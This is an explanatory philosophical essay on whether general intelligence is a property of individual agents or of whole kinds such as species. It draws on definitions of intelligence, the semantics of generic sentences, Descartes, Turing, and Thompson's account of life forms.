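# Whether general intelligence belongs to a species or to its individual members

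## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across many types of task. Psychologists test for it in people, biologists look for it in animals, and computer scientists have tried since the 1950s to build machines that have it. People also ascribe it to whole kinds, meaning classes of agents that share a name, such as a species, an alien race or a line of robots. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, calls *Homo sapiens* the most generally intelligent species on Earth. The *general intelligence* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes humanity as the "one organism" known to have it.

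Such remarks leave it unclear whether the intelligence belongs to every human being, to the typical human being, or to the species as something distinct from its members. Two imagined cases illustrate the difficulty.

Suppose an alien race sends a single envoy to Earth. Within a month the envoy speaks Portuguese, has found a gap in a published proof, and can repair a tractor. Is the race intelligent? Most people would say yes without much thought. But the envoy may be ordinary at home, or may be the cleverest individual the race has produced in a thousand years. Someone who says yes might mean that the other aliens are as capable as this one, or only that a race with even one such member counts as intelligent.

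Suppose a factory builds a hundred robots that all run the same program. Each goes to a different workplace and learns a trade there. A year later, one welds, another keeps accounts, another sets broken bones, and none can do another's work. Judged by what it can do today, each robot is a narrow specialist. Together, the hundred can do most of the work a small town needs. Is the group generally intelligent, even though no robot in it is?

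The ability clearly belongs to the envoy as an individual, and the doubt is whether it also belongs to the envoy's kind. The robots show breadth only when considered as a whole family. The story leaves open whether the welder could still learn bookkeeping and whether the robots ever pass work to one another, and both details will matter.

### Three definitions, and what has the intelligence in each

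The answer depends on what general intelligence is. Researchers have offered dozens of definitions, but current writers mostly use three.

The oldest sense of "general intelligence" comes from mental testing. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one sort of mental test tended to do well on other, seemingly unrelated ones. He attributed this to a common factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that some researchers define intelligence as *g*. Finding such a correlation between tests requires many test-takers, so a psychologist who gives the alien envoy forty puzzles, and has no other alien to test, cannot calculate *g* from the forty scores.

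Individual IQ scores also depend on other people. Alfred Binet compared each child's result on his 1905 test with those of children the same age. When Lewis Terman adapted the test at Stanford, he had to revise it because the French age norms did not fit American children. The same performance could put a child ahead of her peers in one country and level with them in the other. Today's tests set the average at 100, and as Legg and Hutter point out, a score still only places someone relative to a larger group. On this definition, then, intelligence belongs to an individual considered as a member of a tested population.

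Legg and Hutter wanted to measure the intelligence of machines. A relative score seemed useless to them for this purpose, because one program may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the field of competitors changes every year. They collected ten definitions by psychologists and based their own on what these had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that takes in perceptions from its surroundings and sends actions back in pursuit of a goal, such as a dog, a fly or a chatbot. The envoy also qualifies, and its intelligence can be measured without testing a second alien. The definition applies to a single agent and doesn't refer to a population. Legg and Hutter remark that practically every definition they know of treats intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with something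 outside it.

Legg and Hutter's definition leaves open what counts as one agent. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition works only once someone has drawn the line between agent and environment and settled the agent's goals. This hardly matters for the envoy, whose skin will do as a boundary. The hundred robots are harder, because they could be a hundred agents, each part of the others' environment, or one agent with two hundred hands, and the definition is compatible with either.

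Legg and Hutter also noticed that their sources disagreed about whether intelligence depends on what an agent can do now or on what it can learn to do. A young child learns fast but can do little, so whether the child is as intelligent as an adult depends on which of these counts. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, firmly favours learning. He argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's score as high as they like with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, meaning how well a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into competence at a range of tasks that are new to it.

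He uses chess to show how people go wrong here. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn something else. A chess program needn't have learned anything, because the intelligence may have been in the programmers who wrote it.

Chollet treats the bearer as a system that we track over time, accounting separately for what it had at the start. He distinguishes handling situations new to the system from handling situations new to both the system and its developer. He notes that the two are the same if the developer counts as part of the system. So his account also requires someone to decide what counts as part of the bearer.

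Under this definition, whether a robot is generally intelligent depends less on its current trade than on whether it could learn others, and how much practice it would need. If the welder could learn bookkeeping as readily as the bookkeeping robot did, each robot may be generally intelligent, and the case as first described was misleading. The puzzle remains if learning one trade has left each robot unable to learn the others.

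Klotz lists the same three definitions and says they all assume that intelligence is something a system has regardless of context. He prefers to treat the word as a judgement on how a system handles particular situations. Similarly, Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, call the usual picture "individualistic" and argue that intelligence belongs to agents-in-contexts. On their view, the envoy's brilliance would belong to the envoy together with some part of the surroundings. These critics attribute intelligence to more than the individual's body, but that is different from attributing it to the envoy's species.

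### Inherited adaptation and individual learning

Chollet distinguishes a system from its developer, and a similar distinction applies to living things, with evolution in the developer's place. An animal can do some things because of its ancestors' history and others because of what has happened to it since birth.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang bases his account on the difference between adaptation in an individual and adaptation in a species. He defines adaptation as change that tends to help a system achieve its goals better. Some changes come from experience, when the system acts, observes the result, and adjusts. Others are random with respect to the system's past and last only if they happen to help. Roughly speaking, he writes, intelligence is the experience-driven kind of adaptation and takes place within an individual, while evolution is the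 experience-independent kind and takes place within a species. He does not rank one above the other, and notes that fixed responses are more efficient than learned ones where the environment never changes or changes predictably.

Two examples from the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, in a 2021 book excerpt at Literary Hub, fit the distinction well. A frog that catches an insect with its tongue does something clever by instinct. A dog can learn to sit for food, although sitting has nothing to do with finding food. The frog inherited its skill, while the dog learned the trick using an inherited capacity for learning. Wang stresses that neither the complexity of a behaviour nor its likeness to anything humans do affects which side of the distinction it falls on. He also admits that the two sides are often mixed, as when an animal's behaviour changes through maturation and learning at once.

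Wang pictures a system's problem-solving ability as a line plotted over time, and treats intelligence as the line's slope. A purely instinctive system gives a flat line, however high. A single measurement of a person's ability is a fair guide to the slope, because babies start out much alike and later differences come largely from learning. It is no guide for a computer, which may have had the ability from the beginning. Nobody knows what an alien envoy is born able to do. Even an impressive performance on its first day on Earth might be entirely instinctive, so Wang recommends checking whether an alien can adapt to an environment that is new to it.

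A lineage can also be well adapted while its members learn little. By Klotz's figures, horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without anything like general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. Some psychologists worry about the opposite case, in which people score high on general intelligence but behave in ways that damage their species. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* considers several ways to resolve this apparent paradox, one of which is that general intelligence concerns individual rather than collective adaptation.

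Schull (1990), in *Are species intelligent?*, proposes that biologists might usefully regard a species itself as intelligent, because evolution in a species resembles learning in an organism. Schull and Wang can agree that lineages adapt, but they differ on whether to call this adaptation intelligence. In Schull's sense, horseshoe crabs could be an intelligent species.

### Kinds, members and groups

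A member is one individual of a kind, such as the envoy or the robot that welds. Members of a kind need not have any contact with each other. A baker in ancient Rome and a baker alive today are both human, though they can never meet. One can still state facts about the class, such as its average height or its best score on a test, and list everything that at least one member knows how to do.

Here, a group is a set of members organised so that they affect one another's work. Kershenbaum mentions leafcutter ants, whose colonies dig nests many metres deep, with special chambers for farming a fungus. A colony is a group in this sense, but leafcutters as a kind are not, because their many colonies have never dug a nest together. Wang argues that a group's behaviour is often neither the sum nor the average of its members' behaviour, because it also depends on the relations between them, though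 each member's ability still counts. He is willing to treat an institute or a country as a system with goals and knowledge. When a group qualifies as such a system is a separate and large question.

Suppose a family of a hundred robots includes a welder and a bookkeeper but no robot that can do both jobs, and a customer wants a steel gate welded and the cost entered in the accounts. If the robots have no contact with one another, "the family can do both jobs" means only that some member can do each, and the customer has to find the two robots and carry the papers between them. If the same robots pass work to one another, the family is a group as well as a kind, and it can complete the whole order, which no single robot can do.

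According to *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (2024), psychologists generally understand intelligence as something that either individuals or groups have. This leaves out species, which people often call intelligent. Whether one member's intelligence tells us about its species also depends on what intelligence is. If it is one general capability, Kershenbaum observes, then everyone has it and some have more. If it is a bundle of specific skills, any one of them could be absent from a whole species, or from some individuals within it. An alien envoy might then be good at proofs while other members of its species lack that skill.

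### Why the answer matters

The question matters morally if a being's moral status depends on its ability to reason. Newborns cannot reason as adults do, and some adults never can. If belonging to a species that can reason is enough, they still have moral status. If only individual ability counts, their status needs another basis, and an unusually intelligent member of an otherwise unintelligent species might have a claim to moral status that the others lack. Klotz separates intelligence from both consciousness and moral worth, so anyone who follows him may reject the premise that moral status depends on reasoning. Those who accept it have to say whether they mean the intelligence of the species or of the individual.

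The question arises whenever animal researchers report a result. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) call the presence of general intelligence a major evolutionary puzzle in *The evolution of general intelligence*, but the puzzle depends on what general intelligence is and whether individuals or species have it. Kershenbaum describes laboratory experiments in which New Caledonian crows used a short stick to fetch a longer one that they needed to reach food. Particular birds did this, but the conclusion is about the species. Evidence that some crows are better than others at everything need not be evidence that crows as a species outperform pigeons, or vice versa.

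Claims about machine intelligence usually contain the word "human", which can refer to one person or to the whole species. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published by Daily Nous, quotes researchers who hold that large language models already have general intelligence, partly because "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence". That argument compares the machine with one person at a time. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, likewise requires that any definition of intelligence fit a normal, average human being. Yet Weinbaum and Veitas describe the aim of the field as a machine that can perform any intellectual task "a human being is capable of", which can include anything that at least one human can do. Wang also quotes an "employment test" that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which would measure progress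 by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. No living person could do more than a small fraction of those jobs. On this test, the family of robots would be credited with a hundred jobs and the welder with one.

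## What it means to say that a species is intelligent

"Humans are intelligent" contains no word such as "all", "most" or "some", so it leaves open how many humans must be intelligent for it to be true. Linguists call such a sentence a generic. Children understand generics from about the age of two and a half, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, but linguists and philosophers still disagree about what makes one true. The answer affects what people are claiming when they call a species intelligent.

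### Generics and their exceptions

One albino raven makes "all ravens are black" false but leaves "ravens are black" true. A generic sentence like "ravens are black" doesn't mean "most ravens are black" either, because how common a trait is doesn't settle whether people accept the generic. People reject "humans are right-handed", although more than nine humans in ten are, and accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it. They also accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays an egg is female.

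One family of theories appeals to what is normal for members of a kind. "Dogs have four legs" is true, on one version, because each dog would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for it. A dog that lost a leg under a car is no counterexample. "Humans are intelligent" can then be true in spite of newborns and people with severe brain injuries. The theory does badly with mosquitoes, since a mosquito that carries the virus is hardly a normal one. (On a neighbouring view, a generic describes a form of life instead of generalising over individuals, which matters mainly for moral status.)

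On Ariel Cohen's probabilistic theory, a generic can be true because a randomly chosen member is more likely than not to have the property, or because it is likelier to have it than a random member of comparable kinds. The second condition explains why "mosquitoes carry the virus" is true, since mosquitoes carry it more often than other insects do. It would also make "humans are intelligent" true if humans were likelier to be intelligent than other animals, even if most humans were not. Bernhard Nickel offers a counterexample. Suppose that some Dutch sailors are among the best in the world, and that the Dutch have a higher proportion of such sailors than the French or the Germans, but that most Dutch sailors are very bad. "Dutchmen are good sailors" would be true on Cohen's theory, but it seems false. An alien species with a few geniuses and many fools would raise the same difficulty.

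The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, in *Generics: Cognition and Acquisition* (2008), explains generics through psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her work, people may accept a generic based on few cases if the property is dangerous, like the virus, or characteristic of the kind, like a lion's mane. The exceptions also matter. Books that aren't paperbacks are hardbacks, so saying "books are paperbacks" seems to overlook them, whereas a mosquito without the virus merely lacks it. Experiments support the claim about danger: when few members of a kind have a property, people accept an unfamiliar generic about it more readily if the property is dangerous. There is less evidence for the claim about exceptions. If people think of intelligence as characteristic of humans, they could accept "humans are intelligent" without having any proportion in mind.

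A mathematical model by Tessler and Goodman (2019) gives a similar result in a different way. In it, a speaker utters a generic when doing so would bring an uninformed listener's estimate of how common the property is closer to the truth. Whether it would depends on how common the property is in comparable kinds. In most kinds of animal practically no members lay eggs, and in some about half do, so "robins lay eggs" raises the listener's estimate from near zero to about half. The model predicts people's judgements of generics very well. It would explain why someone who knows of hardly any intelligent species might call a new one intelligent even if only a modest share of its members were.

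Some generics do not generalise over members. "Dinosaurs are extinct" is true, but no individual dinosaur was ever extinct, which is why "A dinosaur is extinct" sounds wrong. The linguist Greg Carlson argued in his 1977 dissertation that a plural such as "dinosaurs" can name a kind directly, as "Fido" names a dog. Carlson distinguishes two types of individual, kinds and ordinary objects, and treats Fido as an object that realises the kind *dog* (as set out in lecture notes by Menéndez-Benito, 2007).

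Carlson also thought that the rest of the sentence determines how people understand the plural. "Students are drunk" is about particular students at a particular time, but "Students are intelligent" is about students in general, because intelligence, like being tall or knowing French, is a trait that people usually keep for a long time. So "the aliens are intelligent" should mean more than that a few aliens are thinking well at the moment. Carlson did not say how many aliens would have to be intelligent. He required only that the trait hold with "sufficient regularity", and thought that deciding how much regularity is sufficient was not part of semantics.

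Carlson later gave up parts of this account, and most linguists now treat "tigers are striped" as a generalisation over tigers and "dinosaurs are extinct" as a statement about the kind itself. David Liebesman (2011) disagrees and holds that both attribute something directly to a kind. The standard objection is that "cats lick themselves" normally means that each cat licks its own fur, but if it meant only that the kind licks the kind, it would be just as true of cats that licked each other. Similarly, "humans teach themselves mathematics" could mean that each person learns alone or that people learn from other people, and only the first reading attributes much ability to each person.

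### Seven readings

Linguists have catalogued the ways a kind can get a property from its members. *Generics*, by the philosopher Pelletier (2009), follows a classification that Manfred Krifka and colleagues published in 1995, and *Kinds of Kind Reference*, a conference handout by Krifka, gives one sentence for each entry. Most entries have a counterpart in talk about intelligence. The table adds two readings that the linguists' list does not separate, one for tasks divided among members and one for tasks that members carry out together.

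| Reading | "Xs are intelligent" is true if | A sentence that works in a similar way |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | each X is intelligent | Snakes are reptiles |
| Typical member | normal or usual Xs are intelligent, exceptions allowed | Potatoes contain vitamin C |
| Average | the mean score of all Xs is high enough | The American family contains 2.3 children |
| Best member | at least one X is intelligent | Man set foot on the Moon in 1969 |
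| Composite | each task is one that some X can do | Linguists have more than 8,000 books in print |
| Collective | Xs can do the tasks by working together | The villagers built a bridge |
| Whole kind | the kind itself is intelligent, in a sense that fits no single X | Dinosaurs are extinct |

The typical-member and average readings differ. An average can describe nobody, as with the 2.3 children, and a typical-member claim requires more than every member having the trait. Suppose that every child born in Rainbow Lake, Alberta, happens to be left-handed. Pelletier argues that "children born in Rainbow Lake are left-handed" would still not be true unless something there, perhaps in the water, caused it. Similarly, if an accident killed all the members of an alien race except three geniuses, every living member would be intelligent, but it would still be doubtful whether intelligence was typical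 of the race.

The sentence about linguists is true of the total number of books they have written, and the linguists counted need not have met. Linguists call this a "collective" property, but this report uses "collective" only for what members do together, and "composite" for skills counted across members who may be strangers. A composite differs from a simple sum because each task counts once, however many members can do it.

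The everyday sentence most like the best-member reading is "man set foot on the Moon". Neil Armstrong took the step, and people credit "man" with it. Pelletier notes two odd restrictions on this way of talking. Somebody ate 37 hot dogs in 12 minutes in 2005, but "man ate 37 hot dogs in 12 minutes" sounds absurd, apparently because the feat has to be important for the kind. Armstrong was also an American and a mammal, yet nobody would say that "the mammal set foot on the Moon". Linguists don't agree on why one kind gets the credit and another doesn't. Saying that humanity proved a theorem is a habit of speech, not evidence that other humans could have proved it.

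The alien envoy who learns Portuguese in a month could fit either of two entries on the linguists' list. A film crew might say "we filmed the grizzly" after filming one bear, which represents the species because any other grizzly would have done as well. If the envoy is a representative in this sense, its abilities are a guide to those of other aliens. If it is more like Armstrong, whose moon landing is credited to humanity as a whole, its abilities are not a guide to theirs. The remark "we have met the aliens, and they are intelligent" is compatible with both readings.

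Pelletier offers a test that helps separate the readings. He thinks "Italians are good skiers" is true, even though most Italians do not ski, because those who do are very good by international standards. But "an Italian is a good skier" is false, because the singular seems to refer to a typical or randomly chosen Italian. So a speaker who readily says "these aliens are intelligent" but hesitates to say "an alien of this race is intelligent" is probably thinking of the race's outstanding members.

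His verdict on the Italians seems to conflict with Nickel's on the Dutch, since in both cases a minority excels. The verdicts may differ because most Italians don't ski at all, while most of Nickel's Dutch sailors sail badly. That fits Leslie's suggestion that a member with a contrary property counts more heavily against a generic than a member that merely lacks the property in question. On this explanation, a species with a few brilliant mathematicians could be "good at mathematics" if its other members never attempt proofs, but not if they attempt them and do them badly.

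### Four aliens and six tasks

The readings can differ widely, as a small example shows. Suppose four aliens each attempt six tasks, A to F, alone, and passing five of them counts as general intelligence. Alien 1 passes A and B, Alien 2 passes C and D, Alien 3 passes E and F, and Alien 4 passes A to E.

| Reading | Aliens 1 to 4 | Aliens 1 to 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Every member (lowest score) | 2: below the bar | 2: below the bar |
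| Typical member | 2: below the bar | 2: below the bar |
| Average | 2.75: below the bar | 2: below the bar |
| Best member | 5: meets the bar | 2: below the bar |
| Composite | 6: meets the bar | 6: meets the bar |
| Collective | unknown | unknown |
| Whole kind | no score | no score |

Aliens 1, 2 and 3 each pass two tasks and Alien 4 passes five, so the average is 2.75. If Alien 4 leaves, the best score drops from 5 to 2, but the composite stays at 6 because the other three still cover every task between them. Measured by the composite, those three are as capable as the original four, even though none of them passes more than two tasks.

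The collective row is blank because the table records only what each alien does alone. If the aliens can hand tasks to one another, they may manage all six. They may also manage something that none of them could do alone, or interfere with one another and do worse. The scores also aren't evidence for or against the whole-kind reading. Someone who holds, like Schull, that a species is intelligent because evolution resembles learning would need to know how the race has changed over many generations.

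The relations between the scores hold for any group and any set of tasks. Write P(m) for the set of tasks that member m passes. The best score is the size of the largest P(m), the average is the mean size, and the composite is the size of the union, meaning the set of all tasks that appear in at least one P(m). It follows that

lowest score ≤ average ≤ best score ≤ composite.

The four readings give the same result only if every member passes exactly the same tasks. In that case, it does no harm to leave the reading unstated, but stating it becomes more important as members differ more.

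Population size also affects a species' score. Adding a member can lower the average, but it can never lower the best score or the composite. A population can reach any composite score if it has enough specialists to cover every task. A species of eight billion therefore has an advantage over a species of eight thousand on the composite reading, even if their members are equally able.

The readings can also rank two races in opposite orders. A second race might have four members who each pass A, B, C and D and nothing else, so the race would score 4 on all five readings. It would beat the original four aliens on the lowest, typical and average scores, but lose on the best and composite scores. We therefore have to choose a reading before we can say which race is more intelligent.

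Even the typical-member reading can mislead if someone applies it one task at a time. Suppose three aliens attempt tasks A, B and C. One passes A and B, another B and C, and the third A and C. Two of the three can do each task, so it seems fair to say that these aliens can do A, can do B and can do C. But none of them can do all three. A list of what members typically can do may therefore describe no actual member, even if each entry is accurate.

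All these scores are from a single day. The aliens, like the robots that had each learned one trade, might still be able to learn the tasks they failed. To find out, one would have to test how well they learn and draw up the table again.

### The order of "each" and "some"

The gap between the composite reading and the best-member reading comes from the order of two small words. Compare:

- For each task, there is some member who can do it. In symbols: ∀t ∃m Pass(m, t).
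- There is some member who can do each task. In symbols: ∃m ∀t Pass(m, t).

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". If one member can do every task, then every task has a member who can do it, so the lower statement implies the upper. The upper does not imply the lower, just as everyone having a mother does not mean that one person is everyone's mother. In the alien example, each of the six tasks has an alien who passes it, but no alien passes all six, and even Alien 4 fails F.

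The sentence "Humans can compose symphonies, remove an appendix and prove theorems in number theory" leaves unclear whether one person can do all three, and most readers will not stop to ask. The word "can" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that a person is able to do these things today or that they could have learned any one of them with enough years of training. A person who could have learned any of the three might still not have time to learn all of them.

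### Division and composition

The fallacy of division is the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. An example is the argument that because humans have walked on the Moon and my dentist is human, my dentist has walked on the Moon. The fallacy of composition is the assumption that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. Someone commits it if they test Aliens 1, 2 and 3, find that each passes two tasks, and conclude that the race has only two skills.

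Neither pattern is always wrong. If every part of a machine weighs something, so does the machine. Whether one may pass from a kind to a member depends on the reading:

- On the every-member reading the step is valid, because the claim already covers each member.
- On the typical-member reading it is reasonable but may fail. If dogs have four legs and Fido is a dog, Fido probably has four legs, and the news that he has had an accident cancels the inference.
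- On the average, best-member, composite, collective and whole-kind readings the step has no warrant without further information about how alike the members are.

People seem inclined to infer from a generic statement about a kind of animal that nearly all its members have the property. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues told volunteers what percentage of an unfamiliar kind of animal had some property. Many volunteers accepted the generic statement that the animals had the property when the figure was 50, 30 or even 10 per cent, especially if the property was dangerous or characteristic of the kind. When volunteers heard only the generic statement and had to estimate the percentage, their estimates were very high and often reached 100. So a hearer can take a generic statement to cover nearly every member when the speaker based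 it on only a few.

This work used invented animals, and people's estimates are more realistic for familiar kinds. But a newly discovered alien race is about as unfamiliar as a kind can be. Someone who met only the envoy might tell a colleague that the aliens are intelligent, and the colleague might then expect every alien to repair tractors. More careful wording may not help for long, because adults and preschool children often remember statements containing "all", "most" or "some" as plain generics, though they don't remember generics as statements containing those words.

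Klotz argues in his paper on intelligence and extinction that a trait can help individual animals survive yet make their species more likely to die out. He cites a finding by Sol and colleagues (2007) that bird species with relatively larger brains have lower death rates in the wild, and one by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016) that larger-brained mammals run a greater risk of extinction. Large brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, which would make it harder for a population to recover from losses. The logical point is sound and the biology is plausible, but because one finding concerns birds and the other mammals, they do not show that large brains have both effects in the same group of animals.

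### Descartes and Turing

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes adopts the strongest reading of the claim that humans are an intelligent species. He opens by joking that good sense must be the most evenly shared thing in the world, since hardly anyone wants more of it than they have. He then claims seriously that reason is naturally equal in all people, and he is inclined to think that each person has the whole of it. He appeals to the philosophers' doctrine that members of one species may differ by degrees in their incidental features but not in the form that makes them what they are.

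For Descartes, people with equal reason can still perform differently. He says he has often wished that his wit were as quick, his imagination as sharp or his memory as full as other people's. He thinks opinions differ because people direct their thoughts along different paths. So on his view, a low score on some task would not show that a person had less reason than others.

Later in the book he supports this claim by comparing the least able humans with the most able animals. He writes that no human being, even among the mad, is too dull to put words together to express a thought, and that people born deaf and mute invent signs for the purpose. He says no other animal does this, however gifted, although magpies and parrots can pronounce words. The claim that every human has reason and no animal does is most likely to fail where the two groups come closest, so comparing their averages would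 not establish it.

A claim about every member is also easy to refute. Some people, for instance after severe brain damage, never use words or signs to express a thought. They are counterexamples to Descartes's statement about even the dullest human, but not to "Humans use language" read as a claim about the typical member. Descartes could reply that such people still have reason but lack a working organ to show it. That would preserve the claim that every human has reason, but we could no longer tell from behaviour who has it.

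Descartes also insists that breadth belongs to a single individual. He calls reason a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation. A machine's parts each need a particular arrangement for a particular action, and he thinks it practically impossible for one machine to hold enough of them to act as reason makes people act in all the circumstances of life. He grants that animals outdo humans at some things, just as a clock measures time better than a person can, but he denies that this shows any intelligence, because the same animals are hopeless at many other things. On his view, then, a collection of separate skills would not amount to reason even in one body, and still less if it were spread over a species.

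Alan Turing requires much less in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaces the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asks "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in this game, not whether all digital computers would, or whether those available in 1950 would. This is a best-member claim that covers possible computers as well as existing ones. A single success would prove it, but it could still be true if every existing computer failed.

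Turing does not care which computer is in question, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other digital computer if it has the right program. He can therefore restate his question about a single computer and ask whether that machine, suitably enlarged and programmed, could play the imitation game well, even though it may play badly under its present program. What the machine could do under another program corresponds only loosely to a human ability, since nobody can install a new program in a person.

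Turing also criticises his opponents for generalising from typical members. People have seen thousands of machines, each built for a narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. He compares them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is therefore silly. Elsewhere he answers an objection based on theorems in mathematical logic, which show that for any given machine of a certain sort there are questions it cannot answer correctly. A human who answers one of these questions has beaten only that machine. Another machine might answer the same question, and Turing points out that there would be "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". The theorems therefore do not show that any single question defeats every machine.

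Descartes and Turing contradict each other about machines. Descartes holds that practically no machine could use language or act with human breadth, while Turing believes that some imaginable machine could converse well enough to pass for a person. But Descartes's claim about humans is also of a different kind from Turing's claim about computers. Descartes's "humans are intelligent" covers every living human, whereas one possible computer would be enough to make Turing's "computers can be intelligent" true. Someone who hears the two sentences together may suppose that computers have reached the position Descartes claimed for humans, but that would require every computer to be intelligent, including pocket calculators.

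### Which reading an argument needs

Klotz's paper, published in August 2026, is a good test, because its argument moves between claims about people and claims about *Homo sapiens*. Most of its factual statements are easy to place once one asks what would make them true:

- The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. This is about the typical member, or perhaps the average one.
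- Lifespans have risen from roughly 30 years before agriculture to over 70 today. This is an average, and many individuals die younger or live longer.
- Humans have eradicated smallpox. No single person did so or could have, and the work took vaccinators in many countries acting to a common plan, so it needs the collective reading.
- Humans have sent "representatives of their species" beyond the atmosphere. The flights themselves were the work of a few exceptional members, and the rockets were the work of large organisations.
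- *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old. This is true of the kind and of no human being.

It is harder to tell whether Klotz means the species or its individual members when he calls *Homo sapiens* the most generally intelligent species on Earth. He says this holds "by any reasonable measure", and he may be right, but the achievements he cites are mainly collective. Eradicating a disease shows what millions of people with institutions and written records can do, and is weaker evidence of what one of them could do alone. Researchers would have to test individuals to show that the typical human outperforms the typical chimpanzee or crow.

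The ambiguity matters more in the central step of his argument. Klotz writes that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it, and he lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers. In the typical-member sense, a species has general intelligence if its normal members do. But no typical human can build a nuclear arsenal, and by his figures humans lived for about 290,000 years before they developed agriculture and another 10,000 before they developed nuclear weapons. People were probably about as intelligent individually when agriculture began as they are now. If so, individual intelligence was not enough to produce the danger. Larger populations, organised states and accumulated knowledge were also needed.

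Klotz partly anticipates this. He accepts that human general intelligence works through cultural transmission as well as genes, and says that culture may alter the calculation, for better or worse. His argument is therefore most naturally read as the claim that when intelligent beings live in large numbers and pool what they know, they acquire powers that can destroy them. This is more plausible than the claim that intelligence in each member is dangerous in itself, but narrower, because it does not cover an intelligent species that lives in small, scattered bands.

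Klotz also argues that even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence, one whose goals agree with human values, would inherit the same liability. This follows only if the machine resembles whatever created the danger in the human case. A system as able as one typical person could no more build an arsenal than that person could, though a system able to do what whole societies do might. In reply to a related objection, Klotz says that any system with general problem-solving ability, acting in an open-ended world, would face the same problem. To support that reply with the human record, he would have to show that the danger comes from general intelligence in a single agent, but the record consists almost entirely of what many people did together.

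## Reason as the mark of a kind, and what it does for moral status

Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle attribute reason to the human species because they take "the human being is a rational animal" to describe the human form of life, much as "the bobcat breeds in spring" describes the bobcat's. Their claim does not rest on the species' achievements or on anyone's test scores. If these philosophers are right, the claim stays true even if many human beings cannot reason, and each of those people is an exception that calls for an explanation.

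Reason, in this tradition, is the power to think about what is true and what to do, and to believe and act based on those thoughts. It is close to general intelligence because it can be applied to any subject, which is why Descartes could call it a universal instrument. But the two are not quite the same, since a person can act for reasons and still do badly at most tasks. So if a species has reason, its members' thinking is not confined to one type of task, but that doesn't settle how well they do at any of them.

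### Sentences about a form of life

Michael Thompson gives the fullest modern account of such sentences in *The Representation of Life* (1995). He starts with a nature documentary in which the narrator says that the female bobcat bears two to four cubs in spring, while the film shows one mother with three. If those cubs die, the film-maker can use another family for the summer scenes without deceiving viewers, because the film describes the kind rather than that family. Similarly, "eats worms and fish" could describe one animal, but in a field guide it describes a kind.

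Like other generics, the narrator's sentences mean neither "all" nor "most". "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true, even though most mayflies die long before they could breed. Thompson argues that adding "if nothing interferes" doesn't capture their meaning either. A bobcat cub withers if its mother abandons it and thrives if she nurses it, but only someone who already knows that bobcats nurse their young can tell which is the interference. Abandonment wouldn't count as interference for caterpillars, which feed themselves from the start.

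Thompson also thinks that facts about the kind come first. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium, but in a condor or a human being it is part of growth and self-maintenance. A biologist who watches a cell divide therefore can't say what the organism is doing without some idea of how organisms of that kind live. Thompson calls this background the organism's life form. In his view, even a remark as simple as "the cat is drinking the milk" relies on it.

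On this account, "humans are intelligent" has a reading that the earlier table of seven did not list separately. This life-form reading allows exceptions, as the typical-member reading does, but the mayfly example shows that the exceptions can be the majority. It is about the kind directly, as "dinosaurs are extinct" is. Unlike being extinct, though, breeding and reasoning are things that a single member of a kind can do.

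On the life-form reading, Thompson says, if S's are F and S's are G, then S's are both F and G. This inference fails for statistical generalizations. Repeating it often enough produces a long description that fits no member of the kind. For example, each of the three aliens described earlier could do only two of the tasks A, B and C. If each task belongs to the aliens' form of life, then "these aliens do A, B and C" is true on the life-form reading, although no alien does all three. A kind could therefore be generally intelligent in this sense without having a generally intelligent member. Thompson grants that many of the features in the description must also be found in many individuals, which limits how much a kind can differ from its members but still allows some difference.

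### The case for a rational life form

A life form supplies a standard for its members. Thompson infers from "the S is F" and "this S is not F" that this S is defective in not being F. A cat born blind is defective because cats see, but a cat that cannot tell a ripe tomato from a green one is not defective, although a human being with the same eyesight would be. Thompson contrasts this with being merely statistically unusual. A member of a class is unusual if it does not do what most of the others do, but what they do has little bearing on it.

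Philippa Foot applied this pattern to conduct in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She treated practical reason, the power to act on thoughts about what to do, as a faculty that belongs to human beings the way sight does. Combined with Thompson's account, her proposal gives the following argument.

1. Anyone who describes an organism as alive and doing something relies on a conception of its life form.
2. Statements about a life form are neither universal nor statistical, so an individual exception does not refute them.
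3. A life form can include the power to reason, just as it can include sight.
4. The human life form does include it.
5. So a human being who lacks reason lacks something that belongs to human life, and is no counterexample to "the human being is a rational animal".

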